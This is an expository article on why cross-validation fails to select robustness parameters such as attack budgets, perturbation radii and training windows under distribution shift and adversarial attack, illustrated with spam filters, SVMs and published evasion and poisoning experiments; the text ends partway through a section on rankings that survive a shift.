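# Choosing a robustness level when cross-validation fails: models whose data may shift or be attacked

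## What cross-validation measures and what it takes for granted

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on new data. An analyst trains the model on part of a data set, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with a different part as the test each time. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace the version with a single split to work in psychology from 1931 and the repeated versions mostly to the 1970s. Today cross-validation is a standard way to compare models and tune their settings.

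Some settings, though, specify how much interference or change a model should withstand, such as how many words a spammer may alter in an email before the filter fails, or how far next year's patients may differ from last year's. Cross-validation is a poor guide to choosing these settings because of what it measures.

### A classifier and its mistakes

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of several classes. Spam filters are a common example in security research. A simple filter turns each email into a list of features x, one per word in its vocabulary, each set to 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and labels the email spam if the total passes a threshold. A training algorithm picks the weights using emails whose true label y (spam or legitimate) is known.

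The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of emails that the filter labels correctly. Security researchers usually want more detail, because the two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of spam that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that it blocks. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a detection rate means little by itself, since a filter that blocks everything detects 100% of spam. Researchers therefore choose a false positive rate, such as 1%, set the threshold so that 1% of legitimate emails score above it, and report the detection rate at that threshold.

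Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, use a variant that in effect averages the detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 10%, because blocking a legitimate email does much more harm than letting a spam message through. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* another reason to watch false positives, which is that attacks are rare. If 100 attacks arrive among 10,000 harmless network connections, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate raises 95 correct alarms and 500 false ones.

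### Held-out data and the k-fold procedure

Testing a filter on the emails that trained it overstates how well it will work on new ones. In the extreme case, a filter that only stored its training emails would score perfectly on them and be useless on any others. Analysts therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate the performance of the version they chose.

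The versions often differ in a hyperparameter, a setting that the analyst chooses before training and that the training algorithm does not fit. One example is C in the support vector machine, a classifier common in security work. The algorithm looks for a boundary between the two classes with a wide margin on either side, and C sets the penalty for training examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. A large C makes the boundary follow the training examples closely, including their noise, so choosing C by training error tends to favour a large value. The analyst therefore needs to choose C using emails that are in neither the training set nor the test set, since tuning on the test set inflates the final result. Arp and colleagues looked for ten pitfalls, including this one, in 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper.

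With little data, a single validation set is wasteful and its verdict depends on which emails happened to land in it. K-fold cross-validation gives every email a turn. For 1,000 emails and k = 5 it runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the emails and divide them into five folds of 200.
2. Pick a candidate value of C. Train a filter with it on folds 2 to 5, leaving fold 1 out.
3. Run that filter on fold 1 and note the share of errors.
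4. Do the same with each of the other folds as the one left out, training a fresh filter each time.
5. Average the five error rates. This is the score of the candidate.

The analyst repeats steps 2 to 5 for every candidate value, keeps the one with the lowest score, and trains the final filter with it on all 1,000 emails. In symbols, the score of a hyperparameter value h is

$$\mathrm{CV}_k(h)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|F_j|}\sum_{i\in F_j}\ell\big(\hat f_h^{(-j)}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

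where F_j is the j-th fold, |F_j| the number of cases in it, and f̂ with the superscript (−j) the model trained with setting h on everything outside that fold. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, though any other measure of error can take its place. When k equals the number of cases, each fold holds a single case and the procedure goes by the name leave-one-out.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression the score is closer to the average error of models that the same algorithm would produce from other samples of the same population than to the error of the final model. The score also has two smaller biases. Each of the five filters trains on 800 emails while the final one trains on 1,000, which usually makes the score slightly pessimistic. The lowest of many scores is low partly by chance, so the winner's score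 is slightly optimistic. Neither bias matters much in ordinary use, and both have remedies.

### The stationarity assumption

The phrase "the same population" carries a good deal of weight. Write P_D for the probability distribution behind the collected data, meaning how often each combination of features and label turns up, and P_use for the distribution of the cases that the model meets once it is in operation. Stationarity is the assumption that the two are equal:

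$$P_{\mathrm{use}}(x,y)=P_D(x,y)$$

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, describe it as a conventional assumption underlying much of machine learning, cross-validation included. The place where it enters is easy to miss, because the formula for the score contains no distribution at all. It appears when one asks what the score is an estimate of. Let R_D(f) be the average loss of a model f on cases from P_D, and R_use(f) its average loss on cases from P_use. If the collected cases are independent draws from P_D, then each email in a left-out fold is a fresh draw from P_D as far as the filter under test is concerned, and so

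$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CV}_k(h)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\hat f_h)\big]$$

with f̂_h trained on a fraction (k−1)/k of the data. This much is a theorem, and it holds whatever the future brings. But whoever installs the filter cares about R_use. To read the score as a forecast, one has to put R_use in the place of R_D, and stationarity is what permits the exchange. No step of the procedure checks it.

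Shuffling can even hide a change that happened during data collection. If the style of spam changed halfway through the year, random folds put late emails in every training set, so the score is for a filter already trained on examples of the new style. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) reports the same worry about random splits in earlier research. Arp and colleagues point to malware studies that overrated their detectors by mixing older and newer samples.

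### How the assumption breaks

Any difference between P_D and P_use is a distribution shift. The usual names for shifts depend on which part of the distribution changes. P(x, y) equals P(x), the mix of inputs, times P(y | x), the chance of each label given the input. It also equals P(y), the share of each class, times P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within a class. The table lists the three main shifts and two kinds of attack.

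| Name | What happens | In a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) changes, P(y \| x) stays the same | The firm opens an office in Madrid and much more of its mail is in Spanish |
| Label shift | P(y) changes, P(x \| y) stays the same | Spam grows from half of all mail to nine-tenths, but looks as it did before |
| Concept drift | P(y \| x) changes | Staff begin to treat a newsletter they used to welcome as spam |
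| Evasion | An attacker manipulates the cases that a trained model has to classify | A spammer writes "che4p" for "cheap" |
| Poisoning | An attacker manipulates the training data | A spammer sends junk full of ordinary office vocabulary, and the filter, after retraining on it, blocks real business mail |

The terminology varies. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which gives compact definitions of all three shifts, calls label shift "prior probability shift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) separates "real" drift, a change in P(y | x), from "virtual" drift, a change in P(x), and notes that some authors use "drift" only for gradual changes.

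Which shift is plausible depends partly on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the features cause the label. Label shift suits the opposite case, and the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of disease, which causes symptoms. Spam is arguably closer to the disease example, since the sender's purpose comes before the wording.

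The choice of measure also matters. Suppose a filter misses 10% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail. Its overall error rate is 5.5% when spam makes up half the mail and 9.1% when spam makes up nine-tenths, even though the filter has not changed. Pure label shift does not affect the detection rate or the false positive rate, because each is calculated from one class only. Evasion lowers the detection rate, but the false positive rate stays roughly where the designer set it, because a spammer can rewrite spam but not other people's legitimate mail. Detection at a fixed false positive rate is therefore a convenient measure of evasion.

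*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment. It dates the first poisoning attacks on spam classification to 2008. Poisoning can upset validation in two ways. If the bad examples are already in the collected data, they also appear in the left-out folds, so the score measures performance on a mix of clean and bad data. If they arrive later, through retraining, the model in use is no longer the one the analyst validated.

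Biggio, Fumera and Roli observe that attacks and ordinary drift call for different evaluations. For drift, the question is how quickly a classifier recovers after the data have changed, while for an attack it is which threats the designer should counter before deploying the classifier.

### Noise and the wrong target

A validation score can thus be wrong for two unrelated reasons, which a line of algebra separates. For a final model f,

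$$\mathrm{CV}_k(h)-R_{\mathrm{use}}(f)=\big[\mathrm{CV}_k(h)-R_D(f)\big]+\big[R_D(f)-R_{\mathrm{use}}(f)\big]$$

The bracket containing the score is mostly sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of cases in the collection. If a filter's true error rate is 5%, a test on 1,000 independent emails has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and a test on 100,000 has one of about 0.07. Cross-validation is somewhat noisier than these figures suggest, because the folds share training data and their errors are correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that textbook 90% confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the expected 10%.

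*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) divides the variance of the cross-validation score into a part due to the random assignment of cases to folds and a part due to the sample itself. A balanced design such as k-fold removes most of the first part. The second part is the same for every design that trains on the same fraction of the data, so reducing it takes more data.

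Collecting more of the same kind of data does not change the difference R_D(f) − R_use(f). Suppose that a filter misses 2% of plainly written spam and 60% of disguised spam, and that none of the collected spam is disguised. After deployment, spammers disguise 30% of what they send. The filter now misses 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4% of spam. A collection a hundred times larger, from the same period, would still give an estimate of about 2%, with a very narrow confidence interval about 17 points below the true rate.

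Learning theory has the same division. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues a line of work that bounds a model's error on the target distribution, the one it will face, by its error on the source distribution plus a measure of the shift between them. The source error can be estimated from the collected data, but the size of the shift must be estimated using cases from the target distribution, if any are available, or assumed.

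Cross-validation can estimate the wrong quantity and still select the right model. Arlot and Celisse note that for model selection, the scores need to put the candidates in the right order. If every candidate lost the same 17 points, the order would not change. But it can change when the candidates differ in a hyperparameter that affects how many points each one loses.

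## Parameters that encode an expected attack or shift

One family of hyperparameters has a direct effect on how much a model loses when conditions change. A robustness parameter is a setting of a learning method that states how much attack, contamination or shift the model should withstand, and the value an analyst chooses for it is the robustness level. Many methods give it the same mathematical form. Let U_ρ be the set of changes that the method guards against at level ρ. Level 0 allows no change, and each higher level allows everything the lower ones do and more. Training then looks for the model with the smallest loss after the worst change in the set:

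$$f_\rho=\arg\min_f\;\max_{u\in U_\rho} L\big(f,\,u(D)\big)$$

Here D is the collected data, u(D) is the same data after the change u, and L is the total loss. At ρ = 0 this is ordinary training.

A practical way to recognise such a parameter is to check whether its value has a unit outside the model, such as words per email or months of data, and amounts to a forecast that can turn out wrong. For example, a limit of five words per email is a forecast that no spammer will remove more than five telltale words. The number of trees in a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, involves no such forecast.

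### The number of features an attacker may delete

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) gives an early, clear example. Its parameter K is the largest number of features that may vanish from any one case after training, as when a spammer drops words or a camera loses pixels. The method starts from the hinge loss, the usual training loss of a support vector machine (SVM). This loss is [1 − y w·x]₊, where y is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, w holds the weights, x holds the features, and [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero once a case lies on the correct side of the boundary with a score w·x of at least 1 in absolute value.

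The most harmful deletion is easy to find. Feature j contributes y·w_j·x_j to the correct answer, so the worst an adversary can do is to remove the K largest contributions. If s_K is their sum, training becomes

$$\min_w\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\big[1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+s_K(w,x_i,y_i)\big]_+$$

Globerson and Roweis turn this into a quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The formula contains both C, the ordinary hyperparameter from the previous section, and K, the robustness parameter.

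Suppose a spam email contains four telltale words, and a filter scores it by adding the words' weights and subtracting 1. With weights of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 2.5. If the spammer removes the two most useful words, the score drops to 0, on the decision boundary. Four equal weights of 0.875 give the same initial score, but two deletions only lower it to 0.75, so the filter still catches the email. Training against two deletions (K = 2) therefore favours even weights. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) uses a related bound on the effect of K changes to justify capping individual weights in a malware detector.

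In a toy problem with 20 features, Globerson and Roweis deleted one highly informative feature from the test cases with varying probability. They set K to 1, which matched the attack they had planned, and chose only C by cross-validation. The ordinary SVM's error rose with the probability of deletion, while the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant.

On MNIST handwritten digits, they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random and chose K on held-out images that "underwent the same pixel deletion as the test set", which they considered necessary for a fair comparison with the SVM. The best K rose with the number of deleted pixels but stayed well below it, because random deletion does less harm than the worst case. This procedure is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but choosing K this way requires a sample of the future damage, which someone installing a spam filter usually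 doesn't have.

In Globerson and Roweis's spam experiments, the robust classifier beat the SVM on one public data set even when nobody had deleted any features. Setting K = 0 gives the ordinary SVM, so a positive K must have helped on unaltered mail. They suggest that the data were already changing or that the SVM overfitted its 50 training emails. If overfitting was the reason, K was acting as ordinary regularisation.

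### The perturbation radius

In image recognition the best-known robustness parameter is the perturbation radius ε, the largest amount by which an attacker may change each pixel. Adversarial training applies the most harmful such change it can find to each training image and fits the model to the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

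$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, and the condition under the maximum means that no pixel changes by more than ε. In practice, an algorithm approximates the maximum by changing the input in small steps that increase the loss, and it moves the input back into the allowed range whenever a step goes outside it. The designer has to specify the allowed changes before training.

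The early values of ε came from arguments about sensors and eyesight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that if a camera records brightness in 256 steps, a classifier should not react to changes smaller than a step. For MNIST they used a much larger value, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, arguing that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set of changes that captures visual similarity, and used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

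On CIFAR-10, their ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Their adversarial training reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. On MNIST, the robust network's accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded 0.3. Training with a larger radius usually lowers clean accuracy more. In *SORA* (2026), a study of faster adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% to 67.7% as the training radius grew from 4/255 to 16/255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports slightly lower test performance at 8/255 than at 4/255. Choosing the radius by clean accuracy would therefore favor smaller values, though not always zero, because adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the clean error of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84%.

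Since then, researchers have often set this parameter by convention. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robust training methods, still uses 8/255 for most data sets and 0.3 for MNIST. It uses the larger value because MNIST is an easier task, but a task's difficulty is weak evidence of what an attacker could do.

For decision trees, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, write that perturbation sizes have so far "been chosen arbitrarily for each dataset". They propose a rule for the size at which to test models. Train a plain random forest, then search for the radius at which attacks cut its accuracy by a tenth. In symbols, they look for the ε that makes

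$$\eta(\varepsilon)=1-\frac{\text{accuracy under attacks of size }\varepsilon}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

equal to 0.1. They keep the target low because detectors would probably notice larger changes. The rule is repeatable and makes data sets easier to compare, but somebody still has to pick the 10%. The answer also depends on the defender's own model. On three of the four data sets for which they plot results, deeper trees led to a smaller radius, although the depth of a defender's trees has no bearing on how much an attacker can change.

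### Contaminated shares and memory windows

Other robustness parameters concern the training data. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes a poisoner's budget as a fraction α: with n training cases, the attacker may add αn bad ones. Robust statistics has a similar quantity. A common model of contaminated data is

$$P_D=(1-\alpha)P_0+\alpha Q$$

where P_0 is the distribution of interest and Q can be anything. A trimmed estimator has an assumed α built in. Take the mean of twenty numbers after dropping the two highest and the two lowest. Two absurdly high entries do no damage, but with three, one stays in the average. Cross-validation is an awkward guide to how much to trim, because a model that correctly ignores the bad cases loses points for getting them "wrong" in the left-out folds.

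A model that follows drift has a memory window W, the length of the recent past on which it trains. Suppose an analyst estimates some quantity, such as the average number of links in a spam email, from W weekly readings. Each reading has noise variance σ², and the true value moves by v per week. The average of the readings lags behind the present by about vW/2, so its expected squared error is roughly

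$$\frac{\sigma^2}{W}+\frac{v^2W^2}{4},\qquad\text{smallest at}\qquad W=\Big(\frac{2\sigma^2}{v^2}\Big)^{1/3}$$

A longer window averages out more noise but is slower to reflect change. If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window length W shrinks to a quarter of its previous value. Old data can supply the noise level σ and the past drift speed v, but choosing W for next year means assuming next year's v. Randomly shuffled folds hide the drift, so cross-validation with them tends to favour the longest window.

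The radius of an uncertainty set, which limits how far the whole distribution may move, is another parameter of this kind.

### Regularisation and robustness in the support vector machine

Regularisation discourages a model from following the noise in its training data, typically by adding a penalty on large weights. It looks like a different tool from robustness, partly because more data affects the two differently. A spam filter trained on ten million emails instead of a thousand has less noise to follow, so the penalty can usually shrink relative to the training loss. But if a spammer can delete five words from an email, more training data doesn't change that.

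Goodfellow and colleagues show that an attack radius and an L1 penalty can also differ mathematically. In logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss than the SVM's, an attack of radius ε reduces every case's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is inside the loss, so it hardly matters for cases the model classifies with great confidence. L1 regularisation adds the same sum outside the loss, where it counts however confident the model is. When they trained neural networks on MNIST, a radius of 0.25 worked well, while an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too large.

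The SVM is the hard case. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that a regularised SVM is the same as an unregularised one trained against worst-case noise. Let δ_i be the disturbance of training case i and let c limit the total over all m cases. With ordinary Euclidean distance, and for training data that no linear classifier separates perfectly, the result is

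$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^m\big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big]_+\;=\;\min_{w,b}\;c\|w\|+\sum_{i=1}^m\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+$$

The number b sets the threshold. The left side has a noise budget and no penalty, and the right side has a penalty and no noise. The proof fixes a classifier (w, b) and works out how much damage the noise can do:

1. Moving case i by δ_i changes its score by at most ‖w‖·‖δ_i‖. The hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls, so the total loss grows by at most ‖w‖ times the sum of the ‖δ_i‖, which is at most c‖w‖.
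2. Because the data are not separable, the classifier gets at least one training case wrong. The hinge loss of that case is already positive and rises in step with any further move in the wrong direction. Spending the whole budget on it adds exactly c‖w‖.

The worst damage is therefore exactly c‖w‖ for every classifier, and both sides have the same solution. If the data are separable, the right side is in general only an upper bound. The usual SVM penalises the square of ‖w‖ and multiplies the training loss by a constant C, but Xu and colleagues note that this changes only the scale of the trade-off. A small C corresponds to a large noise budget. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) remarks that the equivalence gives a new way to understand the SVM's tuning parameter.

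The shape of the penalty also reflects an assumption about the disturbances to expect. The Euclidean penalty treats disturbances in all directions alike. If the budget instead limits the total size of the changes across features, the matching penalty applies to the largest weight. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) draw on this line of work in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* to show that the right regulariser for a linear classifier depends on the kind of evasion it faces.

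### What cross-validating the penalty selects

Because c is a noise budget, an analyst who cross-validates an SVM is, in a formal sense, choosing a robustness level from the data, but that level does not depend on any attacker. Suppose two firms have identical email archives, but one faces a spammer who changes two words per message and the other faces a spammer who changes twenty. Cross-validation with the same folds gives both firms the same c, because the scores depend only on the archive.

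Cross-validation does pick up the ordinary variation between samples from the same population. In a further proof, Xu and colleagues treat a fresh test set as a disturbed copy of the training set, and pair test cases with training cases of the same class that lie within some fixed distance. However small that distance, the share of cases they can pair approaches 100% as the two sets grow. With enough data, a tiny allowance per case is enough for good performance on new mail of the same kind, but it may be far too small for the changes a spammer makes.

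The budget c is also easy to misread, because it covers the whole training set rather than each case. A spammer who moves each of 400 emails by 0.5 uses a total of 200. Xu and colleagues point out that allowing a disturbance of size c in each of m cases can require a penalty coefficient as large as mc, which they call overly conservative. That seems right for random noise, which is unlikely to push every case in the most harmful direction, but a determined spammer can rewrite every message.

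The regularisation coefficient c can be set without cross-validation if the analyst has a probability distribution for the total disturbance. The best c is then the expected value of that disturbance, because the penalty c‖w‖ is proportional to c. Few people have prior beliefs about a regularisation coefficient, but someone who knows the sensors or the spammers may have some about the size of the noise, and can base the forecast on them. Another suggestion is to split the training data in half and treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other. This has the same problem as cross-validation, since both halves come from the same past.

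Clean accuracy can be a weak guide to this setting. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* compares two linear SVMs, one with C = 100 and one with C = 0.01, that tell handwritten eights from nines. These values were chosen to give similar accuracy on clean digits, yet the more strongly regularised model (C = 0.01) resisted evasion better. Choosing between them by validation accuracy could therefore come down to chance.

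### A running example

This example uses an invented spam filter, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The designer can train the filter with no, medium or strong protection, for instance by raising K. Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated emails that the filter labels correctly, and accuracy under attack is the share of emails arriving under attack that it labels correctly.

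| Protection | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 30% |
| Medium | 96% | 70% |
| Strong | 92% | 85% |

Cross-validation on clean mail estimates the accuracies in the middle column, so it selects "none". With 10,000 emails, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.2 points, so the one-point lead over "medium" is unlikely to be sampling error. Under attack, however, "none" is 40 points less accurate than "medium".

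## Why past data alone cannot settle the choice

Whether "medium" protection in the running example is worth the point of clean accuracy it costs depends on how often attacks occur. Let the attack probability p be the chance that an email met in use arrives under attack. A filter's accuracy in use is then

$$\text{accuracy in use}=(1-p)\times\text{clean accuracy}+p\times\text{accuracy under attack}$$

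| Protection | p = 0.01 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **96.3%** | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Medium | 95.7% | **93.4%** | 88.2% |
| Strong | 91.9% | 91.3% | **89.9%** |

The best choice changes from "none" to "medium" when p passes about 2.4%, and from "medium" to "strong" at about 21%. The firm's email archive and the cross-validation scores are the same in all three columns.

### The argument and its premises

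The example is one case of a general argument:

1. The best robustness level depends on the distribution of the cases that the model meets in use.
2. The same collected data are compatible with several such distributions, which call for different levels.
3. A rule that uses only the collected data gives the same answer whichever of these distributions comes about.

Any such rule therefore picks the wrong level under at least one of them. In symbols, let h*(P) be the best level when the operating distribution is P, and let A(D) be the level that a rule A picks from the data D. If P₁ and P₂ could both follow the same D, then

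$$h^*(P_1)\neq h^*(P_2)\;\Rightarrow\;A(D)\neq h^*(P_1)\ \text{ or }\ A(D)\neq h^*(P_2)$$

Picking at random doesn't help. No pick is right for both distributions, P₁ and P₂, so the probabilities of error under each add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution behind the data determines its value. The best robustness level is not identified, because even exact knowledge of that distribution, P_D, would not determine P_use, the distribution the model will face in use. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) contains a related proof that a model can have the lowest possible average loss on one distribution, be nearly perfect there, and fail on another.

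The third premise is true almost by definition, so any dispute has to be about the other two. One objection to the second is that the archive contains evidence about p, but that evidence covers only last year, when the emails were collected. Ten thousand independent emails without an attack make it unlikely that p was above 0.03% during that period, since the chance of seeing none would then have been below 5%. Spammers may start disguising their mail because the firm has installed a filter, and the archive cannot show that reaction because it was collected before the filter existed.

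No forecast follows logically from past data alone, so cross-validation always relies on stationarity, whether the analyst is choosing the number of trees in a random forest or the number of words a spammer may delete. For the number of trees, stationarity is often close enough to the truth, and a moderate departure from it may leave the best value unchanged. For a robustness parameter and an archive of clean mail, stationarity amounts to setting p = 0. An analyst who cross-validates the parameter on that archive is therefore forecasting that there will be no attacks, even though the likelihood of attacks is what the analyst is trying to determine.

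We can still use past data to estimate each filter's clean accuracy and, if someone specifies an attack, its accuracy under that attack. Sometimes these estimates are enough to choose a filter. If "medium" had a clean accuracy of 97%, the same as "none", it would be at least as good for every p, and nobody would need to forecast p to choose between the two. The argument applies only when the ranking of the filters changes within the range of plausible futures.

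### Three simulated attacks

Biggio and colleagues looked for such changes in three security applications. In each, they wrote down what an attacker knows and can do, altered the training or test data accordingly, and compared the results with an ordinary evaluation.

The experiment on network intrusion detection comes closest to the argument. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. It retrains regularly on recent traffic, which gives an attacker a chance to poison it. Each packet of traffic enters the model as a list of 256 numbers, the frequencies of the possible byte values. The model is a one-class SVM, which learns the outline of a single class, and it measures the similarity of two packets x and x′ as

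$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\|x-x'\|^2\big)$$

With a large γ, similarity drops quickly with distance and the model tends to form a separate peak around each training packet, while a small γ gives a smoother outline. The experiment compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 0.01.

The initial training set held 20,000 legitimate packets from one day, and the test set held 20,000 from the next day plus 205 malicious ones. The simulated attacker poisoned the training set with packets that had the same byte frequencies as the later intrusions. Such packets can be harmless, because shuffling the bytes of an intrusion preserves the frequencies but stops it from working. Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it performed worse once about 1% of the training set, or roughly 200 packets, was poisoned. The performance of γ = 0.01 hardly changed until the poisoned share exceeded 30%.

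This result directly supports the premise that the best setting depends on conditions in use, provided that those conditions include the data on which the model will retrain. It also shows that the problem extends beyond explicit attack parameters, such as an attack budget, to γ, which looks like an ordinary hyperparameter and which many analysts would routinely cross-validate. Biggio and colleagues recommend 0.01 unless the designer thinks an attacker could not realistically poison more than 1% of the training data, so their recommendation depends on a judgement about the attacker. The experiment cannot show how common such reversals are, because it compared only two values of γ, which the researchers chose to illustrate the problem clearly, and gave the attacker exact copies of the byte frequencies in the test intrusions.

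In the spam experiment, the designer had eight candidates: a linear SVM and a logistic regression classifier, each with a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. The experiment used 20,000 emails from a public collection, the earlier half for training and the later half for testing. The attacker knew every weight in the filter and could change up to a fixed number of words in each spam email, by disguising words typical of spam or inserting words typical of legitimate mail. The best attack makes the changes that lower the spam score most, as with the deletions of Globerson and Roweis.

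When the spammer could change no words, all eight filters performed about equally well. As more changes were allowed, their detection rates fell at very different speeds, and all had reached zero by 30 to 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every level of attack, but an ordinary evaluation would have given the designer no reason to prefer it. Choosing it sacrificed almost no performance on unmodified spam, an easier situation than in the running example, but the designer needed a simulated attack to see the extra security. A spammer who did not know the filter's weights would probably need to change more words to do the same damage.

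The third experiment used a system that checks identity by face and fingerprint together. Such systems were commonly believed to be hard to fool because an impostor would need to fake both. The researchers used comparison scores for 517 people from a public database. Each person had one genuine score per trait and 516 scores from comparisons with everyone else. The researchers simulated a fake face or fingerprint by replacing the impostor's score for that trait with the genuine score of the person being imitated.

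At a threshold where the system accepted 90% of genuine users, it wrongly accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. With a fake face the false acceptance rate rose to 10%, and with a fake fingerprint to about 70%. Biggio and colleagues assumed fakes as good as the real thing, which they concede may be too pessimistic. They also tested only one system, so the experiment does not show an attack reversing the ranking of two candidates. But it does show that a threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 0.1% can produce a rate several hundred times higher. A designer who expects good fakes would want a stricter threshold, even though it would turn away more genuine users.

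### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Models can tie, as the spam filters did, even when there is no attacker. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave differently on other data.

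Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. In a standard model of infection, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for T days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows at the rate

$$\beta-\frac{1}{T}$$

In a simple epidemic model with transmission rate β and an infectious period of T days, early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/T. This rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.7 and T = 2 and when β = 0.3 and T = 10. Yet about 4.5% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 30% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues show forecasts from identical early data whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. In their simulation, the fitted value of T depended on the value at which the fitting algorithm started.

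Early data from an epidemic can be compatible with different futures, even when the model is exactly right and the later course follows the same equations as the early part. Choosing between those futures requires outside information, such as medical studies of how long patients remain infectious.

The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Across several kinds of corruption, a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was not clearly correlated with its accuracy on corrupted ones.

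Medical models gave similar results. The performance of ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, which again differed only in their random starting point, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The team also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from slightly different selections of genetic markers, and trained them on data from mostly British participants. The rank correlation between the models' performance on a British test set and on a "non-British" one was only 0.135.

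Changing the random seed is different from changing the robustness level, and D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where accuracy and good behaviour conflict. For example, a skin cancer classifier may rely on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks improve its test score, so a model that ignores them has to do worse on the test. When a problem is underspecified, a model with the desired behaviour may score as well as the others, but the test score can't be used to find it. They advise testing explicitly for each behaviour the application requires. Someone has to specify those behaviours, which again requires information from outside the data.

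### Rankings that survive a shift

All this would matter much less if models nearly always kept their order when the data changed. There is good evidence that they often do. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many types, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data (its ordinary accuracy) and on data from a different distribution (its shifted accuracy). When they plotted one against the other, the points often fell close to a straight line:

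$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})+b$$

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. If a is positive and all models lie exactly on the line, the best model before the shift is also the best after it, however much accuracy they all lose. R² measures how closely the models fit the line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

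| Training data | Data after the shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in a similar way | 0.996 |
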